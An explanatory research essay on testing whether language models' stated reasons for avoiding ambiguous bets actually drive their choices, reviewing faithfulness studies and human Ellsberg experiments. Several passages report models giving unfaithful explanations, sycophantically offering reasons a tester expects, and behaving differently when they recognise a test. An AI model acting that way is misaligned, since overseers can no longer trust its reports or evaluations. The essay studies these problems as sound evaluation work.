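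When the models could make any change, 97 percent of their suggestions on the income task worked. But the changes were often much larger than necessary. When asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the maximum floor space, in 46 percent of cases.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, success on the income task fell to 36 percent. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change in only 14.9 percent of cases. Random variation does not explain most of these failures. On the income task, 91.4 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt.

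The matching probability is also a boundary of this kind. Suppose a model switches to the pine box when the number of winning balls in the oak box falls to 30. Asked what would make it switch, the model might answer "5", which is true but uninformative, or "49", which is too small a change. A wrong number does not necessarily make the stated reason wrong, because a model could correctly report that the worst case affects its choice but misreport how many winning balls it would give up to avoid that case.

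This distinction helps to explain why *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question, which requires much less than locating the boundary. The experiment used 7,000 pairs of similar questions and covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other language models acted as observers and predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer.

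The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of observers' prediction errors that an explanation removes. If observers are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 80 percent with one, the gain is a third. In the experiment, it ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, depending on the model. Between about 6 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

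Explanations from another model that had given the same answer were almost as useful as a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with those from other families. Across all five families, explanations from other families provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain from a model's own. The small remaining advantage suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves, but most of the gain came from information that another model could also supply.

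The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8 percent for diabetes to 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

None of the questions involved ambiguous gambles. Diabetes questions have correct answers that medical knowledge can help a model find, whereas reasonable people can disagree about how much to dislike unknown odds. A model's explanations for avoiding ambiguity may therefore reveal about as much about its choices as its explanations on the moral dilemmas did, rather than those on the diabetes questions, but only an experiment can establish this.

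The tester could show an observer the model's original choice between the boxes, with or without its explanation, and ask the observer to predict what the model will choose after a peg board determines the mix. The known odds should be close to the matching probability, because if the model nearly always takes the oak box, observers can predict its choices without reading its explanation.

### Changing the reasoning itself

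The studies so far changed the question and compared the answers. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) instead changed the reasoning of twelve open models on 7,186 problems in seven subjects. For each problem, they wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, placed it at the start of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue.

A model counted as faithful on a problem only if its reasoning agreed with its answer both before and after a flawed argument was inserted, and if its reasoning or answer changed. A model that departed from the argument had to identify what was wrong with it. The test excluded problems where the model had reached the argument's conclusion before the insertion.

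By this standard, 49.7 percent of the results were unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion, for example when a model accepted the mistake in its reasoning but corrected it in its answer without explanation. The share of faithful results ranged from 26 percent for Magistral-Small to 73 percent for Qwen3-32B. It was 24 percent for programming, 28 percent for mathematics and 70 percent for legal decisions.

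Under a strict reading of the definition, a model also fails if it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original reasoning and answer, because neither has changed. That would be a good response to bad reasoning, so the 49.7 percent is not the share of answers with invented reasons.

Training may also affect the score. A stage of reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers lowered it from 60 to 46 percent in MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 percent in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards do not encourage reasoning that agrees with the answer.

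A tester could begin a model's reasoning with "The pine box might hold no winning balls" in some runs and "The pine box might hold only winning balls" in others. If the premium is higher with the first sentence, a thought about the worst case can influence the choice. That result would not show that such a thought influenced the model's original choice, because the model may not have had one then. The strength of the effect is also hard to predict from RFEval, since comparing bets involves both arithmetic, as in mathematics, and judgement, as in law.

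This method works best with open models. When Han and colleagues tried to simulate the insertion with closed models by using several messages, the models often mistook the added reasoning for something the user had written.

### Training models to explain themselves

Training might teach models to report influences that they often leave out. Cheah and colleagues tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They added a word or a hint to a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might answer that someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report wants to help, but switch to "wants to take credit" when the word "secretly" is added. During training, they rewarded a model for mentioning the addition when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not.

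Before training, what the models mentioned had almost no correlation with what changed their answers. Training raised this correlation to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with added words. With hints such as a teacher's opinion, the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607. The paper gives the same two figures for a different kind of training, in which the models only predicted whether a hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be an error.

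Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions changed the untrained models' answers, and used these records throughout training. If training also changed the models' decisions, part of the higher correlation could come from decisions becoming more consistent with the old records rather than from better explanations.

The improvement carried over to new question sets but mostly not to new kinds of influence. Training Llama on added words gave a correlation of only 0.178 for hints. Training on hints had no such effect for added words, and Qwen did not show the effect either. A model that has learned to report a teacher's influence may therefore still fail to report that a worst case influenced its choice.

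*Self-Interpretability* is more encouraging. Training improved models' reports of how much weight they gave to different features, even for decisions outside the training. These reports are closer to the reason weights a tester would collect for the boxes. But accurate reports from a trained model would not show that the original model's reports were accurate, and the training might also change how much the model avoids ambiguity.

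### When the choice moves but the stated odds do not

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) reports the experiment closest to gambling, which concerns irrelevant pictures. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid $10 or lost $10. The chance of the stock paying $10 was 75 percent if it was good and 25 percent if it was bad. The models did not know which kind they had, but they could learn from the results over six rounds.

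Before each choice, a model saw a picture and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After seeing the stock's result, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good.

Happier pictures made the models more likely to choose the stock. Zheng divided the pictures into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the stock's share of choices by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to report 16.8 points, but there are only nine steps between the lowest and highest groups, so the total is about 15 points. The same calculation for the stated probability gives a change of about 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

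To see what a consistent choice would be, let *p* be the probability that the stock is good. The stock's expected payoff is then

10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

which exceeds the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 0.8. The models often chose the stock at lower stated probabilities, even in a version without pictures. This alone could reflect a liking for risk, but a fixed liking for risk cannot explain why the same stated probability led to different choices after different pictures.

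Timing may explain part of the contrast between choices and beliefs. The models chose soon after seeing the picture, but estimated the probability only after learning the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, the picture had a small but significant effect on the estimate too. The GPT-5 models were less sensitive to the pictures than the older models were.

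A model can calculate the probability that Zheng's stock is good from the earlier results, so the stock is not fully ambiguous. Zheng also did not ask the models for reasons, so the experiment does not show that they explained their choices wrongly. But if a model had cited its estimate of the odds, that reason could not have explained the difference in choices between happy and sad pictures. Likewise, a model's stated belief that nobody rigged the pine box is weak evidence about what caused its choice.

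Some influences on a model's choices may not be in the prompt. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the copy trained on negative reviews. Removing parts of the prompt cannot reveal such an influence, and the model would probably not mention restaurant reviews when explaining its choice.

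### False agreement

A stated reason can also pass the test without having caused the original choice. In these cases of *false agreement*, removing the cited factor lowers the premium, but for another reason.

The model may treat the edit as a hint. A guarantee about the pine box may suggest that the tester wants the model to choose it, and models tend to give answers that seem to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy among its reasons for doubting models' explanations. Sycophancy could lead the model first to give a reason that the tester seems to expect, and then to respond as expected when that reason is removed.

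To check for this, the tester can vary the strength of the guarantee. The table shows the ambiguity premium for two invented models. One follows Ellsberg's milder worst-case rule, giving a weight of 0.8 to its best estimate and 0.2 to the lowest chance of winning. The other becomes more willing to take the ambiguous bet when given any guarantee.

| Guarantee about the pine box | Model that weighs the worst case | Model that follows the hint |
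|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| At least 1 ball of each colour | 0.098 | 0.05 |
| At least 10 balls of each colour | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| At least 30 balls of each colour | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With only the last guarantee, the models look almost the same. The guarantee of a single ball distinguishes them because it is worth very little but sounds just as reassuring. A model that responds to missing information would also change its choices gradually as the guarantee grows, so this check can rule out a simple reaction to reassuring wording, but it can't show whether a model is responding to missing information or to the worst case.

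A related problem is *evaluation awareness*, where a model recognises that a prompt is a test. Mayne and colleagues saw occasional signs of this in their 2026 experiment and warn that it could distort future evaluations. A model that recognises the two boxes as a test of ambiguity aversion may try to show consistent preferences, making its choices match its stated reasons better than they would in ordinary use.

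The tester can add "This is a test of decision-making" to both the intervention and its control. If removing the possibility of blame lowers the premium by 0.07 without this sentence and by 0.02 with it, recognising the test changes the result. If the premium falls by 0.07 both times, either recognising the test has no effect or the model recognised it even without the sentence. Repeating the intervention in a realistic task, such as the choice between dispatch tools, helps to distinguish these explanations. The tester can also check the model's visible reasoning for mentions of a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

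### Acting out a reason

A model may also choose something because it has just written a reason for it. In Zheng's experiment, models were more likely to choose the stock after describing happier memories, even when the picture was the same. After Zheng controlled for the tone of the memories, the picture had no significant effect. This suggests that a model's own text can affect an unrelated decision, though the memories may not have caused the choices.

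A reason for avoiding the pine box is much more relevant to the next choice than a memory of a basketball game. If the model has just written that someone may have rigged the box, that statement may itself cause the model to switch when the tester rules out rigging. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues (2025) checked every suggested change in a new conversation that left out the original prediction.

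The tester can compare a fresh conversation with others that contain an explanation, as in this invented example.

| Text before the choice | Premium after the control edit | Premium with the peg board | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| The model's own explanation, which cites rigging | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A borrowed explanation, which cites blame | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

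The peg board has a large effect only when the conversation already mentions rigging. The written reason therefore influences later choices, but suspicion of rigging had little to do with the original avoidance. The borrowed explanation shows that the effect comes from the mention of rigging rather than from the presence of any explanation. If the interface allows it, the tester should present the borrowed explanation as the model's own earlier answer, since a model may treat a user's words differently from its own.

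A model that reasons before choosing may write about rigging again in a fresh conversation. The tester did not supply that reason, so its reappearance is not false agreement. If the peg board then changes both the reasoning and the choice, suspicion of rigging may well have influenced the choice through the reasoning.

### Repeating the literature

Language models were probably trained on many accounts of ambiguity aversion. That text may include the findings that people often cite missing information as their reason, or that they avoid ambiguity less when nobody can see them lose. A model could then reproduce both the reason and the effect of the intervention, as if describing a human subject.

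Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found such copying in a different bias, loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 a scientific abstract about loss aversion and then offered them bets on a coin toss. GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 times after one that reported almost none, and 1.09 times without an abstract.

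The effect was much smaller for Qwen, at 1.17 against 1.05. The prompt also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. But GPT-4o showed the same pattern with the full papers, at 1.52 against 1.08, even though the paper that reported strong loss aversion described it as a bias.

In another experiment, the models read about invented results from a study of people. Both models showed more loss aversion when the people in the study were loss averse than when they preferred gains. Whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

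The models even adopted preferences that people had not shown. They learned that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had the same value, and that people had preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount, so this choice is not evidence of a preference for Tenits. Yet the models became more likely to choose a safe payment in Tenits.

These experiments show models copying from the prompt, so they do not prove that models repeat published results from memory, but they give the tester a way to look for it. In one version of the prompt, an imaginary study finds that people avoid ambiguity less when the result is private, and in another it finds that they avoid it more. If privacy lowers the model's premium in the first version and raises it in the second, the model is following the reported behaviour rather than a stable concern about blame.

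A model that resists an invented study may still follow the real ones, so the tester can also compare the model's results with published experiments. Among students, hiding which film they wanted roughly halved avoidance, while the nail-board machine did not reduce it. If a model shows the same pattern, the tester should repeat both interventions in unfamiliar stories, such as ones about dispatch tools and sealed crates, which are less likely to remind it of the originals.

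Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that when GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only where the gain and loss were equal and copying did not lower the average payoff. A similar check for ambiguity would make the known box better by one ball, then by ten. Copying should weaken as it lowers the average payoff more, although a mild genuine dislike of ambiguity would do the same.

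### False disagreement

The opposite mistake, *false disagreement*, is to reject a reason that did influence the choice. It happens when removing the reason barely changes the premium because of a fault in the test.

The edit may have failed to remove what the model cited. Asking the model about the edited situation can reveal this, but Zheng's results show that a model's statements and choices can differ. A stronger check is to create the problem deliberately and see whether the edit solves it. For example, if the ordinary prompt gives a premium of 0.12 and the peg board doesn't change it, the tester can write a prompt in which the clerk earns money whenever the player loses. If that raises the premium to 0.25, the tester can then add the peg board and see whether the premium falls.

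If the peg board lowers the premium to 0.12, it can remove suspicion, and its lack of effect on the ordinary prompt counts against rigging as the original reason. If the premium stays at 0.25, the peg board does not remove suspicion as intended, and its lack of effect on the ordinary prompt is very little evidence against rigging. The same check works for blame, by adding a reviewer who criticises every loss, and for missing information, by adding a clerk who knows the mix and refuses to reveal it.

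Even if an edit successfully removes one reason, the premium may not change, because another reason may be enough to sustain it. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier studies for changing only one feature at a time, and their own questions could differ in two. For the boxes, testing every combination of removals shows whether rigging and blame mask each other's effects. A ceiling can also hide an effect, so the tester should compare matching probabilities instead of choices at even odds.

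Random variation can also make a correct explanation look wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating a single run as firm evidence, because a model's answer and its explanation can both change between runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model takes the pine box in 70 percent of runs after an edit. An observer who knows this rate and always predicts the pine box will still be wrong in 30 percent of them.

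Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by asking two models the same questions repeatedly and calculating the best score any observer could reach. For Qwen3-32B, the best possible normalised gain was 77.8 percent, but its explanations achieved only 35.6 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore explained some, but not most, of the failures.

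A tester can calculate the same limit for the boxes from repeated choices after each edit. If the explanations predict the choices almost as well as the limit allows, the remaining errors are not evidence against the stated reasons. If the predictions fall far short of the limit, and the edit has worked on a prompt with deliberate cheating or criticism, the explanations have probably left out something that affected the choices.

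## What the result says about terminal and instrumental motives

A tester may rule out rigging, blame, regret and high stakes all at once and find that the model still gives up some chance of winning to avoid the pine box. The premium that remains is the model's *residual avoidance*. It looks like terminal avoidance, a dislike of unknown odds for their own sake, and the argument for calling it that works by elimination:

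1. A model avoids ambiguity either because it expects some further harm or for its own sake.
2. The tester's list contains every further harm that the model might expect.
3. The edits removed all of them.
4. Whatever avoidance remains is therefore terminal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can fail. In the earlier example with rigging, blame and stakes, 0.03 of the premium remained after the combined edit, and a very small failure in one premise is enough to explain that remainder.

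### Missing reasons and disbelieved edits

The second premise fails if the model has a reason that nobody listed. It might avoid the pine box because it expects an incomplete description to hide other problems, such as a prize that never arrives. To look for such reasons, the tester can ask again for free-text explanations, using the prompt that removes every listed reason. The tester then adds any new reason to the list and repeats the experiment. The model may invent a reason because someone asked for one, so each new reason needs its own edit and its own control. Even then, the tester can never be sure that the list is complete.

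The third premise fails if the model doesn't believe an edit. If a model thinks there is even a 6 percent chance that someone has left no winning balls in the box, its estimated chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.47, which produces a premium of 0.03. Combining edits makes failure more likely. If each of four edits works in 90 percent of runs, independently of the others, all four work in only about 66 percent.

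Both failures make the residual too large, so it is safer to treat it as an upper limit on terminal avoidance. It is an upper limit only if the edits leave the odds as unknown as before. A guarantee of at least 30 balls of each colour removes some of the ambiguity, so it could reduce a terminal dislike of ambiguity as well as the instrumental reasons for avoiding it.

### Avoiding complexity instead of ambiguity

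The first premise can fail too, because a model might avoid the pine box without minding ambiguity at all. One possibility is *complexity aversion*, a dislike of bets that are hard to work out. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, describe a person who treats every prize in a complex bet as if it were worth δ less. If the bet pays *H* for a win and *L* for a loss, this person prefers it to a simple even bet with the same prizes only when their estimate θ of the chance of winning satisfies

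θ > ½ + δ / (H − L)

With prizes of $50 and $5 and a δ of $4.50, the complex bet must have a 60 percent chance of winning. This person would turn down Ellsberg's unknown urn for both colours even though they believe each colour has a chance of exactly one half.

Kovářík and colleagues asked 717 students to rank four bets. In the simpler version, the known bet had a three-in-four chance of winning. A compound bet had the same chance, but a die first selected one of two bags with known contents. The ambiguous bet used a bag with one chip of the student's chosen colour and one of unknown colour, so there were also two possibilities for what the bag contained. If the unknown chip was equally likely to be either colour, this bet's chance of winning was also three in four.

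When the top prize was the smaller of the two used, about 60 percent of students preferred the known bet to the compound one, although the compound bet involved no ambiguity. But 73 percent preferred the compound bet to the ambiguous one. Both of those bets involved two possible bags, so the possibilities were equally easy to count, and students seem to have disliked unknown odds as well as complexity. However, Kovářík and colleagues do not define complexity formally, and having to estimate the odds may itself make a bet more complex.

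Their evidence from larger prizes is less convincing. If δ is fixed, it matters less as the prize grows, so more people should accept the ambiguous bet. Instead, when the top prize doubled, the share preferring the known bet rose from 80 to 89 percent in the simpler version and stayed at about 81 percent in the more complex one. Kovářík and colleagues suggest that the share rose because students estimated the odds more carefully when more was at stake, so fewer were overoptimistic.

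For a language model, the numbered tickets described earlier provide the comparison, because they complicate the bet but keep its odds known. If the residual is 0.06 for the ordinary pine box and 0.04 for the box filled by ticket, at most 0.02 of the 0.06 is specific to unknown odds.

### Responding to the words

A model may also have learned to pick the other option whenever a description contains a phrase such as "unknown proportion". In its training text, such phrases may often shortly precede a choice of the known urn. This learned association need not involve any expectation of harm or any dislike of the situation described. It would remain after every instrumental reason was removed, so elimination would wrongly classify it as a terminal motive.

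The tester can separate the words from the ambiguity by using balls that win because they carry a star, whatever their colour.

| Description of the pine box | Chance of winning | Premium if unknown odds matter | Premium if only the words matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 of the 100 balls carry a star. The balls are red and black in unknown proportion. | Known | None | Positive |
| A clerk poured in starred and plain balls from two sacks without counting them. | Unknown | Positive | None |

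The tester needs several wordings of each kind of prompt, because a model may have learned to avoid an option when it sees a phrase such as "without counting them". Evidence for a motive is stronger if the premium appears wherever the odds are unknown, however the prompt describes them, and disappears where the odds are known. The model should also stop avoiding the unknown odds once the known odds are poor enough.

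### A bet that ambiguity can only improve

Removing reasons one by one is laborious, and a single disbelieved edit can spoil the result. An alternative is to make the ambiguity harmless by changing the rules of the bet. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, did this by drawing two balls from the same urn, returning the first before drawing the second. The bettor wins if the colours match. If a share *p* of the balls is red and the rest are blue, then

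P(win) = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

The squared term can't be negative, so the chance of winning is never below one half. With 80 red balls in 100, the chance of two reds is 0.64 and the chance of two blues is 0.04, for a total of 0.68. The total is the same with 20 red balls. The worst urn has 50 of each colour, which is what the known urn contains, so nobody can rig the unknown urn against the bettor by changing its mix. If every mix is equally likely, the average chance of winning is about 0.67.

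Someone who follows the strict worst-case rule should therefore be indifferent between the urns, and anyone who gives some weight to the better mixes should prefer the unknown one. Yet 44.6 percent of the 708 subjects valued the two-ball bet on the known urn more highly. With a $3 prize, subjects valued that bet at about $1.10 on average and the two-ball bet on the unknown urn at about $1.01. They were also asked to value a one-ball bet on the known urn, and 54.9 percent valued the unknown two-ball bet less than that.

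These percentages come from reported values, not from direct choices between the bets, so some indifferent subjects probably appeared to prefer one bet by chance. The difference in averages is harder to dismiss as noise, because it is more than seven times its standard error.

Jabarian and Lazarus checked whether subjects knew that an uneven mix is better. The 179 people who also saw partly described urns valued an urn with 40 to 60 red balls at $0.99 on average, one with 60 to 100 at $1.32, and one with 95 to 100 at $2.08. Most ranked these bets correctly, and seeing them first did not reduce the paradox.

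But the same group valued the completely unknown urn at $0.97, about as much as the urn with 40 to 60 red balls. The 40-to-60 urn gives at most a 0.52 chance of winning, while an urn whose mix could be anything gives 0.67 on average. Either a dislike of the wider ambiguity cancelled out the better odds, or many people saw that 95 red balls were good without realising what this implied for an unknown urn. Another group valued a three-ball bet on the known urn at $0.98 on average, although its one-in-four chance of winning $3 is worth only $0.75. This also makes it doubtful that subjects worked out the odds accurately.

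Jabarian and Lazarus also could not rule out that people imagined the two balls coming from separately filled urns. They note that this belief alone can't explain the paradox, since the average chance of a match would still be at least one half. But it could explain the paradox if people also followed the worst-case rule. If one urn held 90 red balls and the other 10, the chance of a match would be only 0.18, so a person who imagined two urns could still be avoiding a bad outcome.

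Complexity is a further problem for the claim that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake. In one two-ball bet, offered to 158 of the subjects, a random draw set the mix and every mix was equally likely, so the odds were complicated but not ambiguous. People marked this bet down relative to the simple one-ball bet almost as much as they did the ambiguous two-ball bet, and the difference was not significant. Across subjects, the two markdowns correlated at 0.92 after adjusting for measurement error. Jabarian and Lazarus accept that a dislike of ambiguity may be hard to separate from a dislike of complexity.

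### Giving the two-ball bet to a model

To measure a premium with the two-ball rule, a tester should compare a two-ball bet on the pine box with a one-ball bet on the oak box, and lower the number of winning balls in the oak box below 50. A two-ball bet on the oak box wouldn't work, because its chance of winning can't fall below one half either. Moving away from an even mix would only improve it. A model that cares only about winning should choose the pine box once the oak box has fewer than 50 winning balls. If it still takes the oak box with 45 winning balls, it accepts a chance at least 5 percentage points lower to avoid an ambiguity that can't hurt it.

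Two more bets help identify the cause. In this invented example, each matching probability comes from comparing one draw from the oak box with the two-ball bet in that row.

| Two-ball bet | True chance of winning | Matching probability, first model | Matching probability, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known even mix | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Mix determined by one of 101 tickets | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
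| Unknown mix | At least 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The first model prices both calculable bets almost correctly and marks down only the bet with unknown odds. The second prices every two-ball bet about the same, including one with known odds, so it is probably avoiding the calculation or failing at it. The tester should ask, in separate conversations, for the lowest possible chance of winning from the pine box. If the model answers below 0.5, it does not understand that the ambiguity is harmless.

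An easier bet draws one ball from each box and pays if the colours match. As with Raiffa's coin toss, the unknown share of red cancels out, so the chance of a match is one half. Jabarian and Lazarus included bets like this, and people valued them less than two draws from the known box. The arithmetic is simpler for a model too, so a model that avoids the bet is less likely to be doing so by mistake.

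In both designs, the worst case and any rigging of the mix are irrelevant, and the model does not have to trust a guarantee. They do not rule out blame or regret, since a critic who has not done the calculation could still complain about the unknown box after a loss. The tester should therefore keep the result private, as in the earlier test for blame.

### When ambiguity can help

In *A Variation on Ellsberg*, Eliaz and Ortoleva (2011) made both the size of the prize and the chance of winning it ambiguous. Their bag held 20 black chips and 40 chips that were red or green in unknown proportions. The known bet paid $20 for a black chip. In the doubly ambiguous bet, a red chip paid $1 for every red chip in the bag, and students could choose the same bet on green instead.

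With *x* red chips, the expected payment is (x/60) × x dollars, which is $1.67 with 10 red chips and $15 with 30. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is $8.33, compared with $6.67 for the known bet. The analysis covered 80 students who ranked the bets consistently. Of those who preferred the known bet to an ordinary ambiguous bet for $20, 40 percent liked the doubly ambiguous bet best.

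These students accepted more ambiguity for a possible advantage. That doesn't prove they had no terminal dislike of it, because a large enough gain can outweigh a dislike. Eliaz and Ortoleva also show that the worst-case rule can produce the same ranking if every probability distribution the person considers assigns enough probability to a large number of red chips. If a model stops avoiding ambiguity when ambiguity becomes useful, the tester learns that the possible gain outweighed any dislike it had.

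### Choosing a rule that is always worse

In an experiment very close to Ellsberg's design, Kuzmics and colleagues used a known urn with 49 white and 51 red balls and an unknown urn with green and yellow balls. A correct bet on white, green or yellow paid $10. Before the bets took effect, subjects would see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn. They had to decide in advance how to bet after each of the four possible sequences of colors.

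The most common plan, which 13 of the 27 subjects chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows and on white after one of each. Another plan is better for every mixed urn. If the share of green balls is ω, each of the two mixed sequences has a probability of ω(1 − ω). Betting on white after both of them contributes

2 × ω(1 − ω) × 0.49 = 0.98 × ω(1 − ω)

to the chance of winning. Betting on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green contributes

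ω(1 − ω) × ω + ω(1 − ω) × (1 − ω) = ω(1 − ω)

With 30 green balls in 100, these contributions are 20.6 and 21 percent. The second plan does better unless the unknown urn holds only one colour, in which case the plans are equal. Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose a plan that another plan beat in this way. The worst-case rule and the other standard models of ambiguity aversion never recommend such a *dominated* plan.

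The better plan never raises the chance of winning the $10 prize by more than half a percentage point, which is worth 5 cents, so missing it cost subjects very little. They may also have found the four-part decision confusing. Kuzmics and colleagues answer this objection with an unpaid follow-up question about what subjects would have chosen without seeing any draws. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed sequences, 15 would have chosen white, compared with 2 of the 9 whose plans fitted expected utility. This links the dominated plans to ordinary Ellsberg behaviour, although the sample is small. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2018), in *Choices in ambiguous settings*, registered bets on white after mixed draws as a main outcome, but only in May 2018. The sessions ran in April and May, so some of the results may have come before the registration.

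### What happens when someone explains the hedge

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023), the dominated choice was easier to recognise. The experiment used the same urns without preliminary draws. Some subjects could choose a fourth bet, in which the experimenter tossed a coin and bet on green after heads and on yellow after tails. By Raiffa's argument, this bet has exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, one percentage point more than a bet on white.

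Before choosing, some subjects watched a video explaining why the coin bet wins half the time. Others watched both that video and a counter-argument that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed. Neither video recommended a choice. Subjects without the coin option heard that they could toss an imaginary coin. The table gives the share who bet on white.

| Available bets | No video | Hedge explained | Hedge and counter-argument |
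|---|---|---|---|
| White, green, yellow or the coin bet | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| White, green or yellow only | 45% | 27% | 58% |

The videos gave no new facts about the balls or the prizes, so if they changed what people chose, some of the original choices came from an incomplete understanding of the bet, as Kuzmics and colleagues argue. With the coin option, the distribution of choices differed clearly between the group that saw no video and the group that saw both (p = 0.007), but the evidence for a fall in bets on white, from 37 to 23 percent, was weaker (p = 0.057). Without the coin option, the rise from 45 to 58 percent could be chance.

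After both videos, 58 percent chose white when they had only an imaginary coin, and 23 percent did so when they could commit to a real one. This difference is large, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. It fits the standard models of ambiguity aversion, which allow people to choose white only when they can't commit to the coin. Those models don't explain why 23 percent still chose a known 49 percent chance over a known 50 percent chance.

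A tester can give a model the same two arguments in both orders. If the model takes the coin bet after the explanation, it may have chosen the oak box earlier because it failed to notice the hedge. It may also be following whichever argument sounds like advice, so the tester needs a version with only the counter-argument. If the model correctly states that the coin bet is better and still takes the oak box, misunderstanding is less likely to explain its choice.

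### Whether human avoidance is a preference

These results bear on an older dispute about whether people who avoid ambiguity are expressing a preference or making a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational means also accepting behaviour that most economists would call irrational, such as refusing free information. They hold that someone who has chosen rationally should not regret the choice after seeing an analysis of it that adds no new information.

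An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. A person can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". Under the worst-case rule they prefer "red or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds, because the chance of "black or yellow" could be as low as one third. Now suppose they will learn whether the ball is yellow before they choose. If it is not, the choice is between black and red. Black's chance is then at least one third and red's could be zero, so they switch to black. Someone who foresees this switch would rather not have the information.

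Al-Najjar and Weinstein, like Chen, explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's problems as a rule of thumb carried over from situations where an opponent can manipulate the odds. On this view, people first avoided ambiguity for instrumental reasons, and the avoidance became a habit. The habit would persist after an experimenter removed the opponent, so an elimination test would wrongly classify the avoidance as terminal.

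Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that refusing the information reflects a reasonable trade-off. The person in the example refuses it to keep their original plan, and would accept it if they could commit to betting on red or yellow. Siniscalchi accepts the test of reflection but wants to apply it more strictly, counting only the choices people keep after a chance to rethink them. If people are still comfortable with those choices, a theorist who finds them embarrassing is expressing a personal taste. But Siniscalchi also holds that a rational preference can't lead to strictly dominated choices. In their *Rejoinder*, the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit the founders of the field with exposing a gap in standard theory, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

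Neither side of this dispute could easily call all human ambiguity avoidance a preference. The 23 percent who turned down the coin bet after both explanations made a dominated choice, which Siniscalchi would not count as rational either. The 58 percent who chose white when they had no coin to commit to are better candidates. But 17 percent of subjects in the experiments without the coin option said the videos had made their preference less clear, compared with 3 percent of those with it. Watching a few minutes of video also falls short of the careful reflection either side has in mind.

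A model that avoids ambiguity as often as people do may have copied a preference, a misapplied habit or a common mistake. Matching the human rate doesn't show which one it copied, and neither does finding that the model still avoids ambiguity after every listed reason is removed.

### Reading the four possible results

The table below combines a model's stated motive with its response when the tester removes the listed instrumental reasons. A model states a terminal motive if it says it dislikes unknown odds even when no harm can follow. The premium "shifts" if it falls more than it does after the control edit, and it "persists" if any extra fall is within the limit the tester set in advance as negligible. If the interval is too wide to show either, the tester needs more wordings before using the table. If only part of the premium disappears, the "shifts" row applies to that part and the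 "persists" row to the rest.

| Stated motive and response | What the tester may conclude | What the tester may not conclude | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental, shifts | The removed reasons probably influenced the choice. If removing the cited reason alone has the same effect, the explanation has support. | That the cited reason was the only one, or that the model was not just following a hint in the edit | Remove the uncited reasons alone, and vary the strength of the guarantee |
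| Instrumental, persists | The test does not support the cited reason. If the edit works on a deliberately created threat, the result counts against it. | That the avoidance is terminal, since the model may have an unlisted reason or may be avoiding complexity | Create the cited threat and remove it again, then use the two-ball bet |
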